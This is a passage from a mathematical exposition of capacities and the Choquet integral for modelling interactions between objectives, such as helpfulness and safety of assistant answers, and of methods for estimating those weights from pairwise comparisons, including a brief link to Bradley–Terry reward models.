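# Estimating interactions between objectives from pairwise comparisons

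## Weights on combinations of objectives: the basic definitions

Multicriteria decision analysis is the study of choices between options that differ in several respects, such as answers from an AI assistant that differ in helpfulness and safety. An objective is one such respect (decision analysts usually say "criterion"), and a score is the number an option receives on one objective, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The usual way to combine the scores into one overall value is the weighted sum, which multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results. A weighted sum assigns no weight to combinations of objectives. If people think a helpful answer is worth little unless it is also safe, the value of helpfulness depends on the level of safety, so a single fixed weight for helpfulness cannot represent their view. A capacity is a more general system that assigns a weight to every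 set of objectives. Researchers try to estimate these weights from pairwise comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two options.

Suppose an assistant produces three answers to the same request. Their (help, safety) scores are (0.8, 0.2) for a helpful but risky answer, (0.2, 0.8) for a cautious one and (0.5, 0.5) for a balanced one. A judge who likes balance ranks the balanced answer first. No weighted sum of these scores can reproduce that ranking. The balanced answer's scores are the average of the other two answers' scores, so its weighted sum is always halfway between theirs and can't be higher than both.

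Grabisch and Labreuche (2010), in *A decade of application of the Choquet and Sugeno integrals*, give a starker case. Their decision maker prefers an option with 0.4 on both objectives to either of two options that have 1 on one objective and 0 on the other, and is indifferent between those two. In a weighted sum, the two weights must be equal because of this indifference. If each is w, the preference for balance requires 0.8w to exceed w, which is impossible for a positive weight. They solve this by giving the pair of objectives its own weight.

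### Capacities and the Choquet integral

Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ objectives. A capacity $\mu$ gives a number to every subset of $N$, under these conditions:

$$\mu(\emptyset)=0,\qquad \mu(N)=1,\qquad \mu(A)\le\mu(B)\ \text{ whenever } A\subseteq B.$$

The last condition, monotonicity, means that adding an objective to a set never lowers the set's weight. Many older papers call a weight function that meets these conditions a "fuzzy measure".

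A binary alternative is an option that is either fully satisfactory (score 1) or neutral (score 0) on each objective, and $\mu(A)$ is the overall value of the binary alternative that is satisfactory on exactly the objectives in $A$. Suppose the judge of the three answers gives 0.3 to an answer with full help and no safety, 0.4 to an answer with full safety and no help, and 1 to an answer with both. Then $\mu(\text{help})=0.3$, $\mu(\text{safety})=0.4$ and $\mu(\text{help, safety})=1$, which is 0.3 more than the sum of the other two.

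Real answers rarely score exactly 0 or 1 on every objective, so the judge's capacity needs a rule that extends it to scores in between. The Choquet integral does this by splitting an option's scores into layers. The cautious answer, with 0.2 on help and 0.8 on safety, has a layer of 0.2 on both objectives and a further 0.6 on safety alone. The first layer is multiplied by the weight of the pair and the second by the weight of safety, so the answer's value is 0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.44. The risky answer gets 0.2 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.38, and the balanced answer, which has only one layer, gets 0.50. These values rank the balanced answer first, the cautious answer second and the risky answer third, which matches the judge's order.

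For any number of objectives, sort the scores from lowest to highest, $x_{(1)}\le\dots\le x_{(n)}$, and set $x_{(0)}=0$. The Choquet integral is

$$C_\mu(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(x_{(i)}-x_{(i-1)}\bigr)\,\mu\bigl(\{(i),\dots,(n)\}\bigr).$$

This is a weighted sum whose weights depend only on the order of the scores. In the example, an answer that scores higher on help than on safety has the value 0.3 × help + 0.7 × safety, while one that scores higher on safety has the value 0.6 × help + 0.4 × safety. In both cases, the judge puts the larger weight on the lower score.

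The French analyst Gustave Choquet published the theory of capacities in a long memoir, *Theory of capacities* (Choquet, 1954), which later writers usually date to 1953. His London Mathematical Society obituary, *Gustave Choquet, 1915–2006*, credits him with creating the theory. In the late 1980s David Schmeidler introduced the integral into the theory of decisions under uncertainty, where capacities replace probabilities. Its use for several objectives began in the early 1990s. Grabisch and Labreuche write that this use was at first based on intuition and experiment. They credit Toshiaki Murofushi with the measures of importance and interaction that gave the field a firmer basis, and a 1996 survey by Michel Grabisch with spreading their use.

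### Importance and interaction

Capacity values are hard to read directly, because the weight of a large set mixes the contributions of all the smaller sets inside it. The Möbius coefficient $m(A)$ is the part of a set's weight that none of its smaller subsets accounts for:

$$m(A)=\sum_{B\subseteq A}(-1)^{|A|-|B|}\mu(B),\qquad \mu(A)=\sum_{B\subseteq A}m(B).$$

For the judge above, $m(\text{help})=0.3$, $m(\text{safety})=0.4$ and $m(\text{help, safety})=1-0.3-0.4=0.3$. The coefficients hold the same information as the capacity, and they turn the Choquet integral into a simpler expression, which Marichal, in *Behavioral Analysis of Aggregation in Multicriteria Decision Aid*, writes as a sum of minima:

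$$C_\mu(x)=\sum_{A\subseteq N}m(A)\,\min_{i\in A}x_i.$$

Here that means 0.3 × help + 0.4 × safety + 0.3 × the lower of the two. *RIGA* (2023), a paper on an interactive search algorithm, describes the integral as a weighted sum over an enlarged list of scores, one for each set of objectives. This form is convenient for estimation because the value is linear in the unknown coefficients, even though it is not linear in the scores.

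An objective's own weight $\mu(\{i\})$ is a poor guide to its importance. If an answer is worth nothing unless it satisfies three objectives together, each of them has weight 0 on its own, yet all three are essential. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game, averages what an objective adds to every set it could join:

$$\varphi_i=\sum_{A\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{(n-|A|-1)!\,|A|!}{n!}\bigl(\mu(A\cup\{i\})-\mu(A)\bigr)=\sum_{A\ni i}\frac{m(A)}{|A|}.$$

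In the second form, each Möbius coefficient is split equally among the members of its set. Shapley values always add up to 1. In the all-or-nothing case, each objective's Shapley value is one third. In the running example, they are 0.3 + 0.15 = 0.45 for help and 0.4 + 0.15 = 0.55 for safety.

The interaction index applies the same averaging to pairs. It asks how much more $i$ and $j$ add together than they add separately, given whatever other objectives an option already satisfies:

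$$I_{ij}=\sum_{A\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{(n-|A|-2)!\,|A|!}{(n-1)!}\bigl(\mu(A\cup\{i,j\})-\mu(A\cup\{i\})-\mu(A\cup\{j\})+\mu(A)\bigr)=\sum_{A\supseteq\{i,j\}}\frac{m(A)}{|A|-1}.$$

With two objectives this is $\mu(\{i,j\})-\mu(\{i\})-\mu(\{j\})$, so help and safety have an interaction of 0.3. The index runs from −1 to 1. Grabisch and Labreuche (2004), in *Fuzzy measures and integrals in MCDA*, a chapter on multicriteria decision aid, explain its sign through two extreme judges. An intolerant judge gives each objective alone a weight of 0, so the interaction is 1 and an option is worth its lower score. A tolerant judge gives each objective alone a weight of 1, so the interaction is −1 and an option is worth its higher score. Objectives with a positive interaction are complements, and those with a negative one are substitutes. In the opening case, help counts for nothing without safety,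 so $\mu(\text{help})=0$. Safety then acts as a veto, since the overall value can never exceed the safety score.

With three or more objectives, the interaction index of a pair need not equal the pair's Möbius coefficient. In the all-or-nothing case, every pair has a coefficient of 0 but an interaction index of one half, because the index also includes a share of the three-way term. Interaction describes how a judge values scores together, unlike correlation, which describes how scores occur together in a set of options. Pelegrina, Duarte and colleagues (2020) deliberately link the two in *An unsupervised capacity identification approach based on Sobol' indices* by choosing a capacity that offsets correlations in the scores, without asking anyone for preferences. Such a capacity may give a fairer ranking, but it is not evidence of what any judge prefers.

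### Interactions between pairs only

A full capacity on $n$ objectives has $2^n-2$ free weights, since the values for the empty set and for $N$ are fixed. To reduce this number, Grabisch proposed in 1997 to set the Möbius coefficients of larger sets to zero. In a 2-additive capacity, $m(A)=0$ for every set $A$ of more than two objectives, so only pairs can interact. This leaves one coefficient for each objective and one for each pair, or $n(n+1)/2$ in total. Because the coefficients must sum to 1, $n(n+1)/2-1$ of them are free.

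| Objectives | Weighted sum | 2-additive capacity | Full capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| 5 | 4 | 14 | 30 |
| 10 | 9 | 54 | 1,022 |
| 19 | 18 | 189 | 524,286 |

With three objectives, the restriction removes only one number from the model. With 19, a large data set might support the restricted model, but no data set of human judgements could determine every weight in the full one. *Deck of Cards method for Hierarchical, Robust and Stochastic Ordinal Regression* (2024) calls 2-additive capacities a useful compromise between a simplistic weighted sum and an unwieldy full model. Grabisch and Labreuche add, in the 2004 chapter, that people find interactions among more than two objectives hard to understand. Both arguments are about convenience, and neither shows that real preferences lack three-way interactions. If real preferences do have them, a 2-additive model will spread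 their effect over the pairs.

In a 2-additive capacity the interaction index of a pair equals its Möbius coefficient, and the Choquet integral takes a form that separates importance from interaction:

$$C_\mu(x)=\sum_i\varphi_i x_i-\frac12\sum_{\{i,j\}}I_{ij}\,|x_i-x_j|.$$

The first part is a weighted sum with the Shapley values as weights. The second part subtracts a penalty for imbalance between complements and adds a bonus for imbalance between substitutes. For help and safety, the value is 0.45 × help + 0.55 × safety − 0.15 × the gap between them. The table below gives each answer's value with and without the penalty.

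| Answer (help, safety) | Choquet integral | Weighted sum with Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Risky (0.8, 0.2) | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| Cautious (0.2, 0.8) | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Balanced (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The weighted sum uses the correct overall importance of each of the two objectives but ignores their interaction, so it ranks the balanced answer second instead of first, and someone relying on it would pick the wrong answer.

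Monotonicity limits how large these interactions can be. In a 2-additive capacity, $\varphi_i$ is at least half the sum of the absolute values of all interactions that involve $i$. An unimportant objective therefore cannot interact strongly with any other, and an objective that interacts strongly with one partner can interact only weakly with the rest.

### Why the scores need a common scale

Unlike a weighted sum, the Choquet integral has to establish which score is lower, so its layers make sense only if 0.5 on help and 0.5 on safety stand for equal satisfaction. Grabisch and Labreuche called this assumption very strong in 2004. They gave the example of a car buyer who must say whether a fuel consumption of 5 litres per 100 kilometres is better or worse than a top speed of 200 kilometres per hour, which most buyers cannot answer. The usual workaround is to find two levels, such as "neutral"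 and "fully satisfactory", that mean the same to the judge on every objective, call them 0 and 1, and measure everything else against them. The function that turns a raw measurement into such a score is called the objective's value function.

A change of value function can create or remove an apparent interaction. Suppose we keep the judge's capacity but square every safety score, which leaves 0, 1 and the order of the safety scores unchanged. The risky, cautious and balanced answers then get about 0.27, 0.38 and 0.33, so the cautious answer wins. A plain weighted sum, which contains no interaction, can also reproduce the order that the Choquet integral gave. With weights 0.45 and 0.55 applied to the square roots of the original scores, it gives about 0.65, 0.69 and 0.71. A preference for the balanced answer could therefore come from an interaction or from diminishing returns on each objective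 separately. The comparisons support the first explanation only if we already trust the scores. The proofs about unknown scales address what remains possible without that trust.

Some preferences do not fit any additive model. In the 2004 chapter by Grabisch and Labreuche, the director of a university selects students for a management degree by their marks out of 20 in mathematics, statistics and languages. Among students who are strong in mathematics, the director prefers (16, 11, 9) to (16, 13, 7), because the statistics mark is largely redundant with the mathematics mark. Among students who are weak in mathematics, the director prefers (6, 13, 7) to (6, 11, 9). Both comparisons involve the same two pairs of marks in statistics and languages, (11, 9) and (13, 7). In an additive model the shared mathematics mark cancels, so the director would have to choose the same pair both times, whatever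 the value functions. The director's preferences violate preferential independence, the condition that a score shared by two options does not affect which of them is preferred.

A 2-additive capacity can represent these preferences. One such capacity assigns 0.5 to mathematics, 0.5 to statistics, 0.2 to languages, 0.6 to mathematics and statistics together, and 0.8 to each of the other pairs. The strong students then score 12.7 and 12.1 and the weak ones 9.8 and 9.4, which matches the director's order. Mathematics and statistics have an interaction of −0.4, and languages has an interaction of 0.1 with each of them.

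The Choquet integral also cannot represent some preferences. Grabisch and Labreuche (2010) revisit the director example with marks from −10 to 10, where 0 separates good from bad. The director applies the same rule, but the mathematics mark now lies between the other two for every student, at 4 for students who are good at mathematics and −1 for those who are bad at it. Because the three marks are always in the same order, the integral is a single weighted sum and cannot reproduce the reversal in the director's preferences. Preferences that depend on whether a score is good or bad require a larger object, the bi-capacity, which assigns a weight to each pairing of a set of good scores with a set of bad ones.

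### Other formulas for the same weights

A capacity fixes the value of the binary alternatives and leaves open what happens between them. The multilinear model, which Pelegrina and colleagues use, fills the gap with products in place of minima:

$$F_\mu(x)=\sum_{A\subseteq N}m(A)\prod_{i\in A}x_i.$$

With the judge's capacity it gives the risky answer 0.368, the cautious answer 0.428 and the balanced answer 0.425, so the cautious answer is narrowly the best. The two formulas agree whenever every score is at the top or bottom of the scale, but they disagree about which of these three answers is best. The Sugeno integral, $\max_i\min\bigl(x_{(i)},\mu(\{(i),\dots,(n)\})\bigr)$, compares scores and weights without adding or multiplying them, so it suits scores that only indicate order.

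Marichal proves that the Choquet integral is the only formula that meets four requirements: it is linear in the capacity, it never falls when a score rises, it equals $\mu(A)$ when the objectives in $A$ score 1 and the rest score 0, and changing the unit or zero point of all the scores together changes its result in the same way. The multilinear model fails the last requirement. If both scores of a perfect answer are halved, it gives 0.425 instead of 0.5. Only data can show whether a judge's preferences meet this requirement, so an estimate of an interaction always depends on the formula the analyst chose.

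### From comparisons to weights

Decision analysts often treat a stated preference as an exact inequality: if the judge prefers $x$ to $y$, then $C_\mu(x)>C_\mu(y)$, and the analyst looks for a capacity that satisfies all such inequalities. Statisticians expect people to be inconsistent and model the probability of each choice. In the Bradley–Terry model the log-odds of preferring one option equal the difference between the two options' values:

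$$P(x\succ y)=\sigma\bigl(V(x)-V(y)\bigr),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The S-shaped curve $\sigma$ is the link function, which converts a difference in value into a probability. A Choquet integral of scores between 0 and 1 also stays between 0 and 1, so we scale it before using it as the value in this formula. This gives $V(x)=\beta\,C_\mu(x)$, where a higher $\beta$ means a more consistent judge. With $\beta=1$, even a perfect answer would beat a worthless one only 73% of the time. With $\beta=10$, the judge in the example prefers the balanced answer to the cautious one in about 65% of comparisons and to the risky one in about 77%.

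The same model underlies much of the training of AI assistants. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers collect people's choices between pairs of responses and train a reward model, usually a language model with an added output that gives each response a single number $r$. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, reports that most preference tuning relies on Bradley–Terry reward models. Training minimises

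$$-\log\sigma\bigl(r(\text{chosen})-r(\text{rejected})\bigr)$$

averaged over the recorded pairs, which pushes the number for the chosen response above the number for the rejected one. Adding the same constant to every $r$ changes none of the predicted probabilities, as Lambert points out, so no quantity of comparisons can determine that constant.

In the economics dictionary entry *identification*, Dufour and Hsiao (2008) call two parameter values observationally equivalent if they imply the same probability distribution for the data. A model is identifiable if no two different parameter values are equivalent in this way. A feature of the parameters, such as a sign or a difference, is identifiable if it is the same for all parameter values that are equivalent to each other, even if the parameters themselves are not identifiable. In Dufour and Hsiao's simplest example, a variable has mean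 $a-b$, so observations can determine the difference but not $a$ and $b$ separately. Rothenberg (1971), in *Identification in Parametric Models*, gave a practical test for smooth models by proving that, under weak conditions, a parameter is identifiable among nearby values exactly when the information matrix can be inverted. This matrix measures how sensitive the distribution of the data is to small changes in the parameters.

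Identifiability concerns what could be learned from unlimited comparisons, so it is separate from the question of how many comparisons a good estimate needs. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, apply the idea to learned rewards and observe that ambiguity is harmless when every reward function that fits the data leads to the same decision. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) allows for such ambiguity in its definition of identifiability, which requires only that unlimited comparisons recover a reward function that produces the same behaviour as the true one.

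The three answers show how a feature of the weights can be identifiable even when the weights themselves are not. Suppose the scores are trustworthy, the Choquet integral is the right formula, and the judge reports without error that the balanced answer beats the cautious one and the cautious one beats the risky one. The three values are 0.5, 0.2 + 0.6 × $\mu(\text{safety})$ and 0.2 + 0.6 × $\mu(\text{help})$, so the reports hold exactly when $\mu(\text{help})<\mu(\text{safety})<0.5$. Every such capacity has a positive interaction, since the two weights sum to less than 1. But the size of the interaction could be anything between 0 and 1, and asking about the same three answers again would not narrow it. This uncertainty doesn't affect a choice among these answers, but it can affect a choice involving a new one. If a new answer scores 1 on help and 0.3 on safety, a judge with $\mu(\text{help})=0.3$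 values it at 0.51, just above the balanced answer, while a judge with $\mu(\text{help})=0.1$ values it at 0.37, well below.

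## Fitting the weights to a set of comparisons

Because the Choquet integral is linear in the Möbius coefficients, a preference for option $x$ over option $y$ becomes a linear inequality in those coefficients once the scores are known:

$$\sum_{A\subseteq N} m(A)\Bigl(\min_{i\in A}x_i-\min_{i\in A}y_i\Bigr)>0.$$

Each inequality restricts the capacities to one side of a flat boundary. Monotonicity adds more linear inequalities, and the coefficients must add up to 1. The capacities that agree with all the stated preferences therefore form a polytope, a convex region with flat sides. Optimisation software cannot handle strict inequalities, so analysts usually require a gap of at least $\delta$ between the two values, where $\delta$ is the smallest difference that matters to the judge.

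The polytope is usually large. Grabisch, Kojadinovic and Meyer observe in *A review of methods for capacity identification* (2008) that judges rarely work through more than 20 options, because stating preferences takes so much time. A full ranking of 20 options reduces to 19 inequalities between neighbours, while a 2-additive capacity on ten objectives has 54 free weights. Some preferences also add nothing, because monotonicity already places an option at least level with another if it is at least as good on every objective.

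### Three comparisons and the capacities that fit them

Take a new judge of help and safety, and write $a$ for the weight of help alone and $b$ for the weight of safety alone. The judge states three preferences between answers with these (help, safety) scores:

| Preferred | Rejected | Inequality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | 0.5 > a | a < 0.5 |
| (0.9, 0.3) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.3 + 0.6a > 0.5 | a > 1/3 |
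| (0.2, 0.8) | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.2 + 0.6b > 0.4 | b > 1/3 |

The capacities that fit the comparisons form a rectangle, with $a$ between 1/3 and 1/2 and $b$ between 1/3 and 1. The interaction is $1-a-b$, so it can lie anywhere from −0.5, which would make help and safety strong substitutes, to 1/3, which would make them fairly strong complements.

The value of an answer with more help than safety depends only on $a$, and the value of an answer with more safety than help depends only on $b$. A hundred comparisons of risky answers with balanced ones could therefore determine $a$ to three decimal places without narrowing the range of $b$. A positive interaction requires $a+b$ to be below 1, but the judge's comparisons so far put no upper limit on $b$ except the limit of 1 that applies to every capacity.

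An analyst who wants a single capacity has to add a rule for choosing one.

### Maximum margin

Marichal and Roubens (1999), in *About the Choquet integral as an aggregator in the framework of MCDA*, choose the capacity that satisfies the preferences by the widest margin. Their method, which later authors call maximum split, solves a linear programme:

$$\max\ \varepsilon\quad\text{subject to}\quad C_\mu(x)-C_\mu(y)\ge\delta+\varepsilon\ \text{ for every stated preference } x\succ y,$$

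together with monotonicity and normalisation. The judge only has to say which option is better, and may also rank the objectives by importance or state the sign of an interaction. The assumption behind the rule is that the judge's preferences are as clear-cut as the model allows. Marichal and Roubens warn that the poorer the information, the larger the set of solutions.

With $\delta=0$, the three margins in the example are $0.5-a$, $0.6a-0.2$ and $0.6b-0.2$. Raising $a$ shrinks the first margin and widens the second, so the smaller of the two is largest when they are equal, at $a=0.4375$, where both are 0.0625. The third margin, for safety, is at least as wide for every $b$ from 0.4375 to 1. All of these capacities are equally good by the rule, but their interactions range from 0.125 down to −0.4375. The choice among them depends on the software, and a solver that uses the simplex method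 will stop at one end of the range or the other.

The choice of end can change which new answer is preferred. An answer that scores 0.1 on help and 0.9 on safety is worth 0.45 at one end and 0.9 at the other, while the balanced answer is always worth 0.5. Gilbert, Ouaguenouni and colleagues (2022), in *Cautious Learning of Multiattribute Preferences*, describe the same problem with options that either have or lack each of four attributes. The judge ranks the attributes individually, from the fourth (best) to the first (worst). Utilities of 1, 2, 3 and 5 for the first to fourth attributes fit this ranking, and so do utilities of 1, 3, 4 and 5. An option with the first and fourth attributes beats one with the second and third under the former utilities but loses under the latter. Gilbert and colleagues therefore predict a preference only when all the simplest models that fit the data give the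 same prediction.

### Minimum variance

A rule with a strictly convex objective function has no ties. Kojadinovic, in *Minimum variance capacity identification*, minimises

$$V(\mu)=\frac1n\sum_{i}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{(n-|S|-1)!\,|S|!}{n!}\Bigl(\mu(S\cup\{i\})-\mu(S)-\frac1n\Bigr)^2$$

over the capacities that fit. The variance is zero only when each objective adds exactly $1/n$ to every set it joins, in which case the Choquet integral is the plain average of the scores. The rule therefore gives the capacity closest to a plain average that still agrees with the judge. Kojadinovic shows that this is the same as maximising a form of entropy, and presents the result as the "least specific" capacity. The judge provides the same information as for maximum margin. The added assumption is that, where the judge has said nothing, objectives matter equally and do not interact.

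With two objectives, the variance reduces to half of $(a-0.5)^2+(b-0.5)^2$. In the example, the best values are $b=0.5$ and $a=0.5-\delta$, which is as close to 0.5 as the threshold permits. The interaction then equals $\delta$, the threshold set by the analyst, so raising the threshold from 0.01 to 0.05 raises the interaction from 0.01 to 0.05.

Kojadinovic compares the two rules on four cooks, who have marks out of 20 for frogs' legs, steak tartare and stuffed clams. Among cooks with 19 for clams, the judge prefers one with 18 for frogs' legs and 15 for steak to one with 15 and 18. Among cooks with 11 for clams, the judge has the opposite preference. With a threshold of one mark, maximum margin gives clams an interaction of 0.5 with frogs' legs and −0.5 with steak, while minimum variance gives 0.33 and −0.33. Both rules give the same signs, but the preferences do not determine them. In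 a 2-additive capacity with the same threshold, the preferences only require the interaction with frogs' legs to exceed the interaction with steak by at least two thirds, so interactions of 0 and −0.67, or 0.67 and 0, also fit.

A related rule, minimum distance, replaces the plain average with any starting capacity the judge finds reasonable. It minimises the squared difference between the Choquet integrals of the fitted and starting capacities, averaged over all possible scores. With two objectives and equal starting weights, it gives the same answer as minimum variance.

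### Sampling the whole polytope

Angilella, Corrente and Greco (2018), in *Stochastic Multiobjective Acceptability Analysis for the Choquet integral preference model*, write that choosing only one compatible model "could be considered arbitrary and meaningless". Their method, SMAA, instead draws a large sample of capacities from the polytope. It starts at one capacity that fits, picks a random direction, finds the two points where the line in that direction meets the boundary, moves to a random point between them, and repeats. It then ranks all the options under each sampled capacity and reports how often each option takes each rank and how often one option beats another. For each option that ever comes first, the analyst can also average the capacities that put it there to describe the kind of judge who would choose it.

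SMAA does not optimise an objective function, but it needs a probability distribution over the polytope, usually a uniform one. In the example, a uniform sample gives a positive interaction 37.5% of the time and an average interaction of −0.083. The answer with scores (0.1, 0.9) beats the balanced one in 75% of the sample. These figures are shares of the rectangle's area, and they are probabilities about the judge only for someone who thought every capacity equally likely beforehand. Angilella and colleagues add that even a frequency of 100% does not prove that a preference holds for every capacity in the polytope, since one outside the sample could reverse it.

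Their own example has 18 options and four objectives, with five statements about importance and the signs of interactions but no comparisons of options. Over two million iterations, 13 of the 18 options came first at least once. Option 11 came first most often, in 26% of the sample. The judge had said nothing about the interaction between the first and third objectives, which averages 0.15 among capacities that rank option 11 first and −0.23 among those that rank option 15 first. After three comparisons between options were added, option 11 no longer came first most often.

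### A fourth comparison

Suppose the judge of help and safety also prefers (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 1). Then $b<0.5$. Since $a$ is also below 0.5, their sum is below 1 and the interaction is positive in every capacity that fits the comparisons. Decision analysts call this a necessary interaction, and there are general tests for it.

| Rule | Interaction after three comparisons | Interaction after four |
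|---|---|---|
| All capacities that fit | −0.5 to 0.333 | 0 to 0.333 |
| Maximum margin | −0.4375 to 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Minimum variance, threshold 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Average of a uniform sample | −0.083 | 0.167 |

After three comparisons, the sign the analyst reports depends entirely on the rule used to choose the weights. After four, the judge's choices determine the sign, but the size still depends on the rule, and the sample average is eight times the minimum variance figure. The fourth comparison helps so much because it bounds the one weight that the first three did not. Comparing another risky answer with a balanced one instead would only have bounded $a$ again.

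### Overall ratings instead of comparisons

The oldest method that Grabisch and colleagues review asks for more than comparisons. The judge gives each option an overall rating $y(x)$, and the analyst minimises

$$\sum_x\bigl(C_\mu(x)-y(x)\bigr)^2.$$

Fitting the weights to ratings is a least-squares problem, as in ordinary regression. A rating gives an equation, while a comparison gives an inequality, so a few ratings can narrow down the weights considerably. If the judge rates (0.9, 0.3) at 0.57 and (0.2, 0.8) at 0.50, then $a=0.45$, $b=0.5$ and the interaction is 0.05.

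The method assumes that people can give such numbers, and that they use the same scale for overall ratings as for scores. Small errors matter, since a rating of 0.60 instead of 0.50 for the cautious answer would raise $b$ to 0.67 and make the interaction −0.12. Even many ratings may not give a unique solution, because ratings of risky answers alone do not determine $b$. Grabisch and colleagues regard the need for ratings as the method's main drawback, since judges cannot always supply them.

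### One ranking, five methods

The 2008 review uses Kappalab, a free R package that implements all of these methods except SMAA, to apply them to an invented example. The package handles up to about 10 objectives with a full capacity, or about 32 when interactions are limited to groups of at most two or three objectives. In the example, seven students have marks out of 20 in statistics, probability, economics, management and English, and each mark is either 11 or 18. The judge ranks the students from $a$ to $g$ and considers half a mark a significant difference. No additive model fits this ranking, because the judge prefers an 18 in English to an 18 in economics for students who are good at statistics, and the reverse for students who are not.

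For least squares, Grabisch and colleagues also suppose that the judge rates the students 15, 14.5 and so on down to 12. They use two versions: an exact one, restricted to 2-additive capacities, and a heuristic that starts from equal weights and adjusts only the weights each student's marks bring into play. Both reproduce all seven ratings, yet the overall importance of the subjects (their Shapley values) differs:

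| Method | Statistics | Probability | Economics | Management | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, exact | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Least squares, heuristic | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Maximum margin | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Minimum variance | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Minimum distance | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

Grabisch and colleagues call the maximum margin solution very extreme. It gives probability almost no weight and the top student 18 marks out of 18, because the method maximises the differences between students. They consider the method simple but note that its solution need not be unique. Minimum variance and minimum distance always have a unique solution if any capacity fits the preferences, and when there are few preferences, both methods avoid very uneven weights and very strong interactions. Both also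 leave neighbouring students exactly half a mark apart, the smallest gap the judge's threshold permits.

None of the methods gave statistics and probability equal importance, which the judge wanted, so the judge added that requirement and a similar one for economics and management. The fitted interactions for three of the pairs were then:

| Pair of subjects | Maximum margin | Minimum variance | Minimum distance |
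|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics and probability | −0.27 | −0.21 | −0.21 |
| Statistics and English | −0.03 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Economics and English | −0.06 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

All three capacities satisfy the same ranking and the same statements about importance, but they differ on whether English complements statistics. The judge settled this by requiring subjects in the same group to be substitutes and subjects in different groups to be complements, with every interaction at least 0.05 in size. In the resulting minimum variance solution, nine of the ten interactions were exactly 0.05 in size, so their sizes came from the judge's threshold.

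Grabisch and colleagues present this back-and-forth as the normal way to work, with the judge saying more in response to each fitted model. This is a sensible way to build a model that a judge will accept, but using it to find out from comparisons whether objectives interact is circular, because the judge states the signs of the interactions directly.

### When no capacity fits

The polytope can also be empty. Angilella and colleagues check this by maximising $\varepsilon$, much as in the maximum margin method. If the largest possible value is zero or less, no capacity satisfies every strict preference. Grabisch and colleagues distinguish two causes. The judge may have been inconsistent, for example by preferring an option that is worse on every objective, or by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Alternatively, the preferences may be coherent but beyond what the model can represent.

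Suppose a judge prefers (0.5, 0.5) to (1, 0) and also prefers (0.7, 0.2) to (0.5, 0.5), where each pair gives the scores for help and safety. To fit both preferences, a weighted sum with weight $a$ on help and $1-a$ on safety would need $a<0.5$ and $a>0.6$, which is impossible. This happens even though the preferences contain no cycle and the judge never prefers an answer that is worse on both objectives. The scores may be wrong. If the help score of 0.5 should be 0.4, and the 0.7 should be 0.95, then a weighted sum with 0.4 on help and 0.6 on safety fits both preferences without any interaction.

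An analyst can find the smallest group of conflicting statements and ask the judge to reconsider them, or allow interactions among larger sets of objectives. No 2-additive capacity could match the signs that the judge demanded for the five subjects, and Grabisch and colleagues found a fit only after adding three-way terms. Allowing larger interactions makes the model more flexible but adds weights that the data may not determine. It doesn't help with two objectives, because a 2-additive capacity is already fully general in that case.

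The last remedy is to accept an imperfect fit. A method by Patrick Meyer and Marc Roubens, which the review calls generalised least squares, still minimises the sum of squared differences between the Choquet integrals and the overall ratings, but it treats the ratings as unknowns. These only have to follow the judge's ranking, with a gap of at least $\delta$ between neighbours. On the student example, the method found a 2-additive capacity that kept the judge's ranking and the required signs, although four of the six gaps between neighbours were less than half a mark. Grabisch and colleagues advise care when the fit is perfect, because many capacities may then fit equally well, and it is hard to predict the characteristics of the one the solver returns.

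### Which errors to penalise

When the fit is imperfect, the analyst must choose how to count the errors. *On the choice of loss function in preference disaggregation* (Zhou, Piao and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of doing this for a related task, in which a judge sorts a few example options into ordered categories and the analyst fits a value function and cut-off points. The standard method minimises the total shortfall, the distance by which examples miss their categories. The alternative minimises the sum of squared shortfalls. Both are tested with the same examples and tuning procedure.

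Squaring the shortfalls raised accuracy by an average of 2.4 percentage points on university rankings with 20 examples, and by up to about 2.8 points in simulations without labelling errors. When 10% of the options were in a category at least two steps from the right one, squaring was up to 9.2 points worse, because it gives large errors too much influence. Squaring brought no apparent gain on four published data sets of human judgements. A compromise that squares small shortfalls but leaves large ones unsquared was within a point of squaring on clean data and avoided most of the loss of accuracy from bad labels. Fitting a probability model did better than squaring in 31 of 41 comparisons and worse in one.

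Much of the gain from squaring seems to come from which model it selects among those that fit equally well. When the true rule was within the family of models, Zhou and colleagues got similar accuracy without squaring by taking the centre of the largest sphere that fits inside the region of compatible models. This suggests that central solutions are better, at least for prediction, than the extreme ones that linear programmes tend to return.

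However, all the value functions in the study are additive, so its results concern accuracy and do not show which rule recovers an interaction. A central solution may not determine the interaction. In the rectangle from the first three comparisons about help and safety, the largest circle that fits has its centre at $a=5/12$, but $b$ can be anywhere from 5/12 to 11/12. The interaction at the centre can therefore be anywhere from −1/3 to 1/6.

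## Proofs about finite, error-free comparisons

Three comparisons did not determine the sign of the interaction between help and safety, but a fourth did. Several proofs show more generally when a judge's answers can and cannot determine an interaction's sign. They all assume that the judge makes no mistakes. Except where noted, they also assume that the scores share a common scale and that the Choquet integral is the right formula.

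### The dean's two preferences

Mayag and Bouyssou (2019), in *Necessary and possible interaction between criteria in a 2-additive Choquet integral model*, start with the university director from Grabisch and Labreuche's chapter, whom they call the dean. The dean compares four students, who have marks out of 20:

| Subject | Student a | Student b | Student c | Student d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 16 | 16 | 6 | 6 |
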